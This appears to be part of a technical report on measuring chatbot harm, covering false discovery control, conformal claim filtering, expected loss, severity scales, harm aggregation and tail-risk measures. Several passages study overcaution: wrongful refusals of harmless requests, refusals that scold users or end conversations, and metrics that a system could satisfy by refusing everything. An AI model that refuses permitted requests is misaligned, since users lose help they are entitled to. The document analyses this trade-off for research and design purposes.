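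Controlling the false discovery rate avoids this, because a growing number of releases makes room for more errors. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review methods that decide each case as it arrives, which would suit a chatbot better than the batch rule of Bai and Jin. Many of them use a budget called alpha-wealth: the system starts with some, spends it on tests and earns more with each discovery. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, describe one called LORD++. It gives draft t a threshold αₜ and releases the draft if its p-value is at or below that threshold. A harmful draft then has at most an αₜ chance of getting through, so the sum of the thresholds is an upper estimate of the number of harmful releases. The method keeps

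(α₁ + … + αₜ) / max(1, answers released so far) ≤ α

With α at 1%, a system that has released 1,000 answers may have used thresholds that sum to up to 10. Each further release raises that limit by 0.01, so the thresholds need not shrink toward zero as long as the system keeps releasing answers. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains a variant called SAFFRON, which leaves more of the limit available for later cases by not counting the thresholds of cases with small enough p-values.

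Lu and colleagues add feedback to this scheme. If an expert later confirms that a draft was harmless, releasing it can't have been an error, so the system removes its threshold from the sum and can use that amount for later drafts. They give real-time screening of language model outputs as one use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) covers the case where an adversary chooses the questions. The model may answer or say that it doesn't know, and the method aims to limit the share of wrong answers among those the model gives.

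A limit on the share of releases that are harmful does not limit the total number of harmful releases. It also allows many harmful releases in a row if the earlier record is good enough. After a million harmless releases, the next 10,000 could all be harmful and the overall share would still be under 1%.

### False claims within one answer

The two standards are easiest to compare when the family is small, as with the factual claims in a single answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into claims, give each a confidence score and delete those below a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to guarantee an error rate on new cases. This guarantees that, with a chosen probability, no false claim remains.

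Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set that standard beside a looser one. Each assigns a loss to an answer after filtering:

any-error loss = 1 if at least one kept claim is false, otherwise 0

share loss = false claims kept / all claims kept, or 0 if the filter keeps none

The average of the any-error loss over many answers is a familywise error rate, and the average of the share loss is a false discovery rate. The share loss is never larger than the any-error loss, so a threshold that meets a 10% limit on any error also meets a 10% limit on the share, but a threshold that meets the limit on the share may not meet the limit on any error. In an invented case, 100 answers contain 10 claims each, and 40 of the 1,000 claims are false.

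| | Loose threshold | Medium threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept per answer | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Answers with one false claim left | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Average any-error loss | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| Average share loss | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| True claims kept, out of 960 | 870 | 585 | 292 |

Limiting the chance of any error to 10% requires the strict threshold, which discards more than two thirds of the true claims. The loose threshold keeps 870 of them, and it is acceptable if the 10% limit applies to the share of errors instead.

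The share loss rises slightly between the medium and strict thresholds because the strict one deletes a larger proportion of the true claims than of the false ones. Any-error loss can't rise when the threshold gets stricter, since deleting claims never creates a false one. Standard conformal methods require that a stricter threshold never increase the loss, so Prinster and colleagues needed a new method for the share. It starts from the strictest threshold and loosens it until the estimated share would exceed the limit. The guarantee has some slack, which depends on how far a single calibration example can move the threshold.

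They tested it on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, with limits on the share of false claims ranging from 0.5% to 10%. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each one. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods. All three methods limited the share of false claims, so the experiment doesn't measure how many true claims would have been kept under a limit on the chance of at least one false claim.

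In an earlier experiment on the same collection of answers, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*) limited the chance that a filtered answer contained any false claim to 10%. The filter kept 24% of all claims on average with Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring, and 39% with a better score. For one answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee of no false claims required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee left almost all of it. Cherian and colleagues therefore propose letting the guarantee vary from question to question so that the filter usually keeps at least 70% of the claims. This helps a reader who sees the guarantee's percentage, but it gives up the fixed limit on the chance of a false claim.

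The share of claims the filter removes depends heavily on the target. Mohri and Hashimoto improved the correctness of GPT-4's answers by 20 to 50% on their datasets while keeping most claims. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) set a stricter target, a 95% chance that search results support every remaining claim. They tested it with GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B, and the filter kept between 11% and 43% of the claims across three sets of questions. On one set, Natural Questions, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported before filtering. After filtering, only 17% of the questions still had any answer, and 89% of those answers were fully supported.

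That 89% excludes empty answers, which count as correct because they contain no false claims. With them included, about 98% of the answers passed, so the filter met its target. It emptied so many answers partly because the calibration set had only 30. At a 95% target, the threshold equals the highest score of any unsupported claim in those 30 answers, so a single high-scoring error can make the filter empty most of the others. More data and better scores would help, but *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that, in general, a filter can satisfy this guarantee and still keep too little to be useful.

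### Errors across tests

A developer who tests a system before release can make a different kind of error by reaching the wrong verdict about the system. For this error, the family consists of tests, and the size of the service doesn't matter.

Suppose a developer tests a system for 20 hazards, and each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that is unsafe on its hazard. If release requires passing every test, the chance of releasing an unsafe system is also at most 5%. A system that is unsafe on chemical weapons, for example, has to pass the chemical weapons test to be released, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so, whatever its results on the other 19. The developer therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. It would need to if passing any one test were enough for release, because the chance for a system unsafe on all 20 hazards could then reach 1 − 0.95^20,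 or 64%, with independent tests.

Requiring a system to pass every test also makes safe systems more likely to be rejected. A system that is safe on all 20 hazards and has a 95% chance of passing each test has only a 36% chance of passing them all, if the results are independent. The 64% figure does apply if the developer publishes a separate safety claim for every test passed, because it is the chance that at least one of those claims is false for a system that is unsafe on all 20 hazards.

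Correction is essential when a developer tries many configurations, such as different filter thresholds, and releases the best one. If 100 configurations are all slightly too harmful and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. *Learn then Test* (2021) tests, for each configuration, the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit, and applies a correction that keeps the familywise error rate at or below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the configurations it selects is over the limit. The developer can then pick any of them, including the one that refuses least.

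*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) simulated this danger with 100 candidates whose true harm rate was 1.1%, against a limit of 1%. The full correction divided a 5% error allowance among 500 tests, five for each candidate. At every sample size, at most one of the 400 simulated runs (0.25%) certified a bad candidate. Dividing the allowance by the 100 candidates instead of the 500 tests would raise the guaranteed ceiling on the chance of certifying any bad candidate from 5% to 25%.

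In the fixed-order procedure that Messoudi and Mansar used, each test can use the full δ, so there is no need to divide it among the tests. Testing stops at the first failure, so the procedure certifies an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also describes this procedure.

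A developer can combine a familywise limit on tests with a looser measure for outputs. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters the claims that models make about images. It limits the share of false claims so that, on average, at least 83% of the kept claims are true. It also uses a familywise correction so that trying many thresholds doesn't undermine that guarantee.

### When one harmful output is too many

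The campaign group's "even once" standard for ChatGPT amounts to a familywise error rate of zero. No service that answers questions can promise that, so in practice zero tolerance means a very low limit on the chance of any failure.

There is a good case for using the chance of at least one harmful output when a single event does damage that no number of good outputs can offset. One example is a working recipe for a dangerous pathogen, because the recipient can copy the recipe and pass it on. Another is an agent deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. This standard has long been normal in other fields. For example, *An exhaustive ADDIS principle for online FWER control* (2023) notes that avoiding any false discovery is often essential in the life sciences.

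The main argument against this metric is that it leads to more wrongful refusals. Suppose System A's developer adds more filters like the earlier one, each catching 99% of harmful outputs and blocking 1% of harmless ones, and all the filters fail independently.

| Filters | Harmful outputs a day, on average | Chance of any in a day | Harmless answers blocked a day | Harmless answers the last filter blocks per harmful one it stops |
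|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | over 99.9% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 199,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 297,000 | 1 million |

Meeting the 5% daily target takes three filters, and the third blocks about a million harmless answers for every harmful one it stops. That could be worthwhile to prevent an epidemic, but it would be unreasonable if System A's harmful outputs are merely rude. The table is also optimistic, because filters trained on similar data probably miss similar things. If 1 harmful draft in 1,000 gets past every filter of this kind, the service will produce about one harmful output a day, however many of these filters the developer adds. It would also be hard to confirm that the third filter works, because ordinary testing would almost never encounter a failure that rare.

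Another objection is that the measure ignores every harmful output after the first each day. If the target allows harmful outputs on at most 5% of days, a service with 19 clean days and 10,000 harmful outputs on the twentieth meets it, while a service with one harmful output every day fails. Once a day has had one harmful output, preventing more doesn't improve that day's result.

Zero tolerance is much more practical for a narrow class of harm. If 1 request in 1,000 concerns dangerous pathogens, the three filters would check only 10,000 requests a day and block about 300 harmless ones. The developer would first need a reliable way to recognise those requests, because a pathogen question misclassified as ordinary biology would never reach the filters.

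## Average harm, weighted by severity

Expected loss, the average severity over all outputs, is a sum of probabilities times severities. If an output can cause harms of severity s₁, s₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected loss = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk analysis as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Expected loss combines the answers into one number. Systems A and B each have an expected loss of 0.0001 per output, and System C has 0.00005. Unlike the chance of at least one harmful output in a day, expected loss includes the harm from every failure after the first.

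### When to release an answer

A developer can put the cost of refusing on the same scale as harm. The general rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for any automated classifier, is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For a chatbot, let p be the probability that a draft answer is harmful, s its severity if it is, and v the value of a harmless answer to the user. Refusing gains and loses nothing. Releasing gains v with probability 1 − p and loses s with probability p, so the system should release the draft when

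p × s < (1 − p) × v

When p is small, this is nearly the same as releasing whenever p × s is below v. The exact threshold is p < v / (v + s).

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together. If a good answer is worth 1 and a dangerously wrong one has a severity of 500, the system should release a draft only when its chance of being dangerous is below 1/501, or about 0.2%. A draft with a 1% chance of being dangerous has an expected gain of 0.99 and an expected loss of 5, so the system should refuse, even though the draft is 99% likely to be fine. Now suppose another user asks for a joke about their boss, where a good joke is also worth 1 and an offensive one has a severity of 2. A draft with a 10% chance of being offensive has an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected loss of 0.2, so the system should release it, even though it is ten times as likely to be harmful as the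 medical draft. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The rule also determines how many filters System A needs. If 1,000 wrongful refusals are as bad as one rude answer, each refusal has a severity of 0.001. The total loss for a day is then the harm that gets through the filters plus 0.001 for each wrongful refusal.

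| Filters | Cost of wrongful refusals | Total loss if each harmful output has severity 1 | Total loss if each has severity 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 100,100 |
| 2 | 199 | 199 | 1,199 |
| 3 | 297 | 297 | 307 |
| 4 | 394 | 394 | 394 |

One filter is best if the harmful outputs are merely rude, and three are best if each output has a severity of 10,000. Negligence law has a similar test, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

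Elkan warns that all losses must be measured from one baseline. In the table, a wrongful refusal counts as a loss and a useful answer as zero. A developer who also credited the system for each useful answer would count every wrongful refusal twice.

Some measures with similar names leave out wrongful refusals. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports an "expected harm" score in which every refusal or empty response counts as zero.

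Refusals also differ in how much they harm the user. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses an AI judge to grade them from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a response that refuses even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation). Grade 2 includes partial refusals that offer a useful alternative. This scale measures the manner of a refusal more than the harm to the user, since a polite refusal in a medical emergency could be much worse than a lecture about a joke.

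Developers can apply the same reasoning without a formula. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) labels each request by its offensive risk, its contribution to an attack, its technical complexity, its benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users would make it. A developer's policy then determines which combinations to refuse. This avoids false precision but makes it harder to check whether two refusals imply the same trade-off.

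The formula depends heavily on p. If the medical draft has a 1% chance of being dangerous but the model estimates 0.1%, the system will release it.

### Severity scales

An AI judge usually assigns the severity scores. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, GPT-4o scores the intent behind each request from 0 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 mean irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 mean lethal or catastrophic harm. The benchmark calculates average severity from these scores. In such an average, seven minor harms with a score of 1 count as much as one lethal harm with a score of 7, although almost nobody would consider them equally bad.

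Like the four-level scale for Claude conversations, these scores rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that when engineers assign quantities to severity bands, each band is typically ten times as severe as the one below it. Grade 5 would then be 10,000 times as bad as grade 1, rather than five times.

Averaging grades and averaging severities can rank two models differently. Suppose one model produces 99 harmful outputs of grade 1 and one of grade 5, while another produces 100 of grade 2. The first has the lower average grade, 1.04 against 2. But if grade 1 has a severity of 1 and each grade is ten times as severe as the one below it, the first model's average severity is about 101, roughly ten times the second's average of 10.

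Multiplying a severity grade by a likelihood grade has the same problem. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that tables combining the two can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the grades with real quantities and probability distributions.

Developers can also report grades without averaging them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, sorts unsafe answers into four levels that combine severity and likelihood. It compares models trained mainly to refuse with models trained by a newer method to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. On malicious prompts, the newer method moved failures from the highest level to a lower one. Readers can see that improvement without agreeing on how many low-level failures are as bad as one high-level failure.

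### The chance that someone acts on an answer

A harmful answer does no damage if nobody uses it. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the severity of an answer by the probability that someone carries out the threat after receiving it. They infer that probability from the skill and resources the threat requires. A grade 1 threat, such as sending a threatening message, requires only basic internet skills. A grade 5 threat, such as building a biological weapon, requires world-class expertise and extensive resources.

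AI models assigned the grades. When grading cost, the chosen model exactly matched human labels in 68% of 115 test cases and came within one grade in 96%. The researchers did not observe how often people act on such answers.

Researchers compared how readily OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b complied with requests at different grades of severity and cost. Their main finding is that models refuse costly, unlikely threats more strongly than cheap, likely ones, which they call inverse risk calibration.

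To look for a cause, Chen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. At the last layer, the probe detected refusal for roughly 10% of the least severe prompts and 80% of the most severe. The rate did not rise steadily with cost. It was about 60% for the least costly threats, a little over 40% for the next two grades and about 80% for the most costly. They conclude that the model responds to severity but hardly at all to cost. However, they tested the probe on one small model, and the effects of severity and cost are hard to separate because the most costly threats also tend to be the most severe.

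Whether the refusal pattern is a mistake depends on the severity scale. Suppose a grade 5 threat has a 1% chance of being carried out and a grade 1 threat has a 50% chance. If the grades themselves measure harm, the expected harms are 0.05 and 0.5, so the grade 1 threat calls for more caution. If each grade is instead ten times as harmful as the one below, the expected harms are 100 and 0.5, and the grade 5 threat calls for far more caution. A developer might therefore be right to refuse help with biological weapons more firmly than with scams, even if almost no one could build the weapon.

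However, the score omits how many people would attempt each threat. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes the number of actors as a separate factor, which would raise the expected harm from threats that require few resources, because many more people can attempt them.

### Equal error rates, unequal errors

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested whether models that make the same number of factual errors also make equally severe ones. The study put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models and scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A score of 0.5 is a trivial imprecision, 2 is a substantive mistake such as the wrong year for a major event, and 4 is a major fabrication such as an invented statute.

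Wang summarises each model with a slope, b, borrowed from earthquake research. The number of errors at or above a given severity falls by a factor of 10^b with each extra point on the severity scale. If b is 1, the number falls tenfold per point. If b is 0.6, it falls only fourfold, so severe errors are a larger share of the total.

In 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models, the two error rates were within 5 percentage points, but the slopes differed clearly enough that their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. That count uses scores based on human consensus. Scores from AI judges alone gave 31 such pairs. Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both made errors on 58.6% of questions but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. DeepSeek's shallower slope suggests that its errors are worse, but the counts from the AI judges don't support this.

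| Severity | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per million questions | Ministral-14B, errors per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2 or more | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek has fewer errors than Ministral, or practically the same number, at every level in the table. The slopes are misleading because Wang's procedure chooses a separate starting point for each model. In the full results, it fits DeepSeek's slope from 0.5 upwards and Ministral's only from 2.5 upwards.

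Comparing the counts directly is more convincing. Among pairs of models with similar error rates, Wang found 58 that differed significantly in the number of errors scoring 3 or more, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. For example, Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B both made errors on about 59% of questions, but Mistral made 7,574 errors scoring 3 or more per million questions and Qwen made 3,252. Those rates come from only about 30 and 13 errors in some 4,000 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

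The scores are also rough. In an audit of 340 answers that the AI judges had scored 2, about a third deserved a much lower score. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the ranking of models by slope almost disappeared. So although equal error rates can hide differences in severity, b does not measure those differences reliably. The study did not cover the most capable models. *HarmProfile*, which collects harmful outputs from such models, finds that their failures become more harmful as capability increases.

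### Disputed weights

Anyone who uses expected loss to choose between systems makes three disputable assumptions: that harms fit on one scale, that they add up across people, and that the average is the right summary of what could happen.

People often agree on which harms are worse but not on how severe they are. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, four annotators ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. They agreed only moderately on the severity of individual prompts (0.43 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability.

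If one annotator's severity scores were all double another's, the two would still rank systems in the same order. But they would disagree about when to refuse, because doubling s roughly halves the threshold for p.

A developer can check whether a disagreement over severity affects the decision. System A should have exactly one filter if a rude answer is as bad as some number of wrongful refusals between about 101 and 10,000. Two people whose estimates differ fiftyfold could therefore choose the same design.

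As an alternative, Kaplan and Garrick suggest measuring different kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, separately. This avoids putting a price on a life in the measurement, but somebody still has to make the trade-off when one system causes more deaths and another causes more lost property.

### Many small harms against one death

In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones, a television station worker, is receiving agonising electric shocks after an accident. The only way to rescue him is to turn off the power, which would make viewers miss the end of the World Cup final. Most people think the station should save Jones, however many viewers there are. But if the audience is large enough, continuing the broadcast minimises expected loss, because any positive severity for missing the match, multiplied by enough viewers, exceeds the severity of Jones's pain.

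The same issue arises for chatbots. If a death has a severity of 1 million and a rude answer has a severity of 1, System A's rude answers add up to the harm of one death every 1,000 days. Someone who finds that absurd could raise the severity of a death, but that only lengthens the interval.

Philosophers disagree about how to treat such sums. John Taurek thought that numbers should not count at all. *Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation* explains that he would flip a coin to decide between saving one person and saving many. Alastair Norcross argues that enough very small harms can outweigh any harm to one person. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. In *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, Zhang (2024) reports that Scanlon later said the treatment of aggregation seemed the "least satisfactory"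 part of his book.

*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) gives a strong argument for adding up harms, based on repeating the same choice many times. Suppose we always prefer giving one person an extra year of life to giving any number of people an extra minute. If we make that choice a million times in a group of a million people, with a different person getting the year each time, everyone gains one year. If we had given everyone the minute each time, each person would have gained a million minutes, or about 1.9 years.

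This argument matters for AI services because they make similar choices millions of times a day. It is weaker when the same people always bear the large harms, since small benefits to others don't compensate them.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that nearly every ordinary activity imposes some chance of serious harm on others, so a ban on trading such risks against small benefits to many would rule out all action. A chatbot that answers medical questions will probably contribute to a death eventually, and so will a delivery company. Jones's case is different because he is already suffering and the station can rescue him.

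Limited aggregation is a middle position. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) describes it as minimising total harm only when the harms are close enough in size. Its supporters would save one person's life rather than any number of people's fingers, but if enough people would each lose an arm, they might save the arms instead. A developer could apply this by averaging minor harms together and setting a separate limit for lethal ones. It is difficult to decide which harms are close enough, because a long series of harms, each slightly worse than the last, connects a rude answer to a death.

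### When rare outcomes dominate the average

Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In their view, the risk is the whole curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage, and the average is only one fact about that curve. For example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people averages one death a year, but any given year has either no deaths or a million.

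Averages work well when there are many small, independent harms. System A's total daily harm will usually be between about 940 and 1,060, close to its average of 1,000. System B has the same average but produces only about 10 harmful outputs a day, so its daily total will usually be between 400 and 1,600. Over a year, both totals will usually be close to 365,000. This makes the average a natural target for a large service, and most training methods also work by improving an average.

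The argument fails if severity has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer too slowly as they get worse. Suppose 90% of harmful outputs have severity 1, 9% have severity 10, 0.9% have severity 100, and so on without end. Each level adds 0.9 to the average severity, so the average is infinite. In Wang's terms, this is a slope of 1 on a scale where each point means ten times as much harm. With a slope of 0.6, each level would add 2.5 times as much to the average as the level below it. Wang's slopes range from 0.57 to 1.31, but they don't show that any model's average harm is infinite, because the scale stops at 4 and its points don't stand for tenfold increases in harm.

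Real harm has a maximum too, and Kaplan and Garrick's curve includes a "maximum possible damage". In the example, the average is 6.4 if severity is capped at 1 million and 9.1 if it is capped at 1 billion. A cap makes the average finite, and the average is not very sensitive to where the cap is set, but it is still hard to estimate from a sample. With the cap at 1 billion, the worst 1 in 10,000 harmful outputs account for more than half of the average, and a sample of 10,000 harmful outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

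Extrapolating from milder errors may not predict severe ones well. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. Only 4 of the 21 predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, and the other 17 were too low.

For rare disasters, analysts therefore build the average from scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how often each sequence of events starts, how likely it is to finish and how much harm would follow. The result can be expected annual damage in dollars, which a developer or regulator can compare with a limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing limits for misuse on expected harm and separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. It applies this approach to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but finds too little evidence on biological weapons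 to support a numerical threshold.

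## The size of the worst outcomes

The two tail-risk measures, value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR), both depend on a tail fraction t, the share of outputs that counts as the worst. If X is the severity of a randomly chosen output, with harmless outputs counting as zero, then

VaR = the smallest x for which P(X > x) ≤ t

CVaR = (E[X; X > VaR] + (t − P(X > VaR)) × VaR) / t

where E[X; X > VaR] is the average severity when every output at or below VaR counts as zero. Analysts usually quote 1 − t, so a 99.9% VaR has a tail fraction of 1 in 1,000.

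The middle term of the CVaR formula handles ties at VaR. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) includes it because the outcomes above VaR may not fill the tail, in which case outcomes exactly at VaR make up the rest. For example, System B produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 10 are harmful, each with severity 100. Its worst 1 in 100,000 outputs are those 10 and 90 harmless ones, so their average severity is 10.

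| Tail fraction | VaR of A | VaR of B | VaR of C | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 5 |

VaR at 99.9% is zero for all three systems, because fewer than 1 in 1,000 of their outputs are harmful. In the last row, VaR makes B look the safest. Exactly one in a million of B's outputs has a severity above zero, so B's VaR there is still zero, and it would remain zero even if those outputs were a million times worse. Acerbi and colleagues point out that people often describe VaR as the largest loss in the worst 5% of cases, when it is the smallest.

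CVaR accounts for how bad the worst outputs are, but the ranking depends on the tail fraction. C is the safest over the worst 1 in 10,000 outputs, but A is the safest over the worst 1 in a million. Their order reverses at a tail fraction of 1 in 20,000.

In the first two rows, CVaR ranks the systems in the same order as expected loss. When the tail is large enough to hold every harmful output, CVaR equals the expected loss divided by t. A developer who limits CVaR over the worst 5% of outputs from any of these systems is therefore limiting 20 times the average harm. A large tail can still be useful, because CVaR over the worst 1% caps the average harm to any group that receives at least 1% of the outputs.

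### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of losses, the first is that if one portfolio loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk can't be lower. The second is that adding a fixed loss to every case adds the same amount to the risk, and the third is that doubling every loss doubles the risk. The fourth, subadditivity, is that the risk of two portfolios together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) describes subadditivity more simply as the property that diversification decreases risk.

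VaR can fail subadditivity, meaning that a portfolio's VaR can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Acerbi and colleagues give an example with two bonds. Each bond normally pays 100, but has a 3% chance of paying 70 and a 2% chance of paying 90. The two never default together. Each bond is worth 98.9 on average, and its loss is 98.9 minus what it pays.

| | First bond | Second bond | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
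| VaR, worst 5% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 27.8 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20.9 | 20.9 | 27.8 |

The chance that a single bond pays 70 is under 5%, so its VaR excludes that outcome and equals the milder loss. With both bonds, the chance that one of them pays 70 is 6%, so VaR includes it. An investor who wanted the lowest VaR would therefore put all the money into one bond.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot's hazards. Suppose 0.08% of its outputs contain dangerous medical advice, another 0.08% encourage self-harm, and each of these outputs has a severity of 10. If a separate team handles each hazard, both teams can report a 99.9% VaR of zero. But 0.16% of all outputs are harmful, so the VaR of the whole service is 10. CVaR is 8 for each hazard and 10 for the service, which is less than the two hazards' sum of 16.

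This matters to anyone who wants to split a risk limit among several teams. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, noted that a firm can't use VaR to allocate limits among its activities. It can use CVaR, because if the teams' limits add up to 16 and each team stays within its own, the CVaR of the whole service can't exceed 16. The union bound likewise makes it possible to split a limit on the chance of any harmful output.

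The financial mathematics paper *Expected Shortfall*, whose title is the banks' term for CVaR, calls talk of non-coherent risk measures "as useless and dangerous as speaking of non-coherent measures of temperature". Tasche (2002) reports in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* that CVaR is the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the probabilities of losses and never falls below VaR.

Coherence rules out VaR but doesn't determine which metric to use instead. Expected loss and the severity of the worst possible output are both coherent. So is CVaR at every tail fraction, including the two that rank A and C in opposite orders. Subadditivity also assumes that the total loss is the sum of the individual losses. If one answer explains how to make a toxin and another how to get it past security, their combined harm could be much greater than the sum of their severities.

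### Why banks changed their measure

Banks have to hold capital against possible trading losses. Under rules from 1996, a bank that used its own models based this capital on a 99% VaR. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, proposed replacing VaR in 2012 and adopted expected shortfall at 97.5% in 2016. Its main reason was that VaR does not measure how large losses are beyond the cut-off, so two banks could need the same capital even if one risked far bigger losses. A bank could also lower its VaR by pushing losses past the cut-off.

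The change from 99% to 97.5% does not relax the capital requirement. If losses follow a bell curve, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the average loss and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34, so the two require almost the same capital. When extreme losses are more common than a bell curve predicts, expected shortfall generally requires more.

A good scoring rule should give the best average score to the forecaster who reports the true value. Such rules exist for averages and, under mild conditions, for VaR. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2011) objected to expected shortfall by showing that no such rule exists for it on its own.

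No scoring rule can make the true CVaR the best forecast for every system. Suppose CVaR is the average severity of the worst half of a system's outputs. Every output from one system has a severity of 1. Three quarters of another system's outputs have a severity of 0, and the rest have a severity of 2. Both systems have a CVaR of 1, so the rule would have to make 1 the best forecast for each. It would then also make 1 the best forecast for an even mix of their outputs, because the average score for the mix is the average of the two separate scores. But the CVaR of the mix is 1.25.

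Fissler and Ziegel (2016) largely answered this objection in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, which proved that good scoring rules exist for forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall together. Another answer is that scoring rules are for comparing forecasters, and a regulator can check a single bank's expected shortfall without one. Under the Basel Committee's compromise, expected shortfall determines a bank's capital, but routine checks of the bank's model still count how often losses exceed VaR.

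### Keeping a chatbot's tail below a target

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) limit the CVaR of a chatbot's answers without retraining the model. They want to control harm as people rate it, but people can't rate every answer before its release, so the system has to rely on a machine's score.

For each prompt in a calibration sample, the model writes many answers, and a filter removes poor ones and near-duplicates to leave a set of candidates. People rate every candidate for harm, and a machine scores it too. For any threshold λ, the system keeps only the candidates with machine scores below λ and records the worst human rating among them. If it keeps none, it declines to answer and records a rating of zero. Raising λ can only add candidates, so the worst rating can never fall.

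The developer then calculates the CVaR of these worst ratings across the prompts and adds a margin for sampling error:

upper confidence bound = estimated CVaR + z × standard error

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The developer raises λ from its lowest value and stops before this bound exceeds the target α. The results might look like this in an invented case where α is 0.25.

| Threshold λ | Average rating, worst 10% of prompts | Upper confidence bound | Within target? |
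|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | No |

The developer would choose 0.4. For a new prompt, the system can then generate answers until one scores below 0.4 and release that one. Any answer below 0.4 is acceptable because the limit applies to the worst of them.

The guarantee holds even if the machine's scores match human ratings poorly. Poor scores only lower the threshold, so the system has to generate more answers before one passes. Refusals count as zero, as in the marginal risk that Bai and Jin define, so a system could meet any target by refusing everything.

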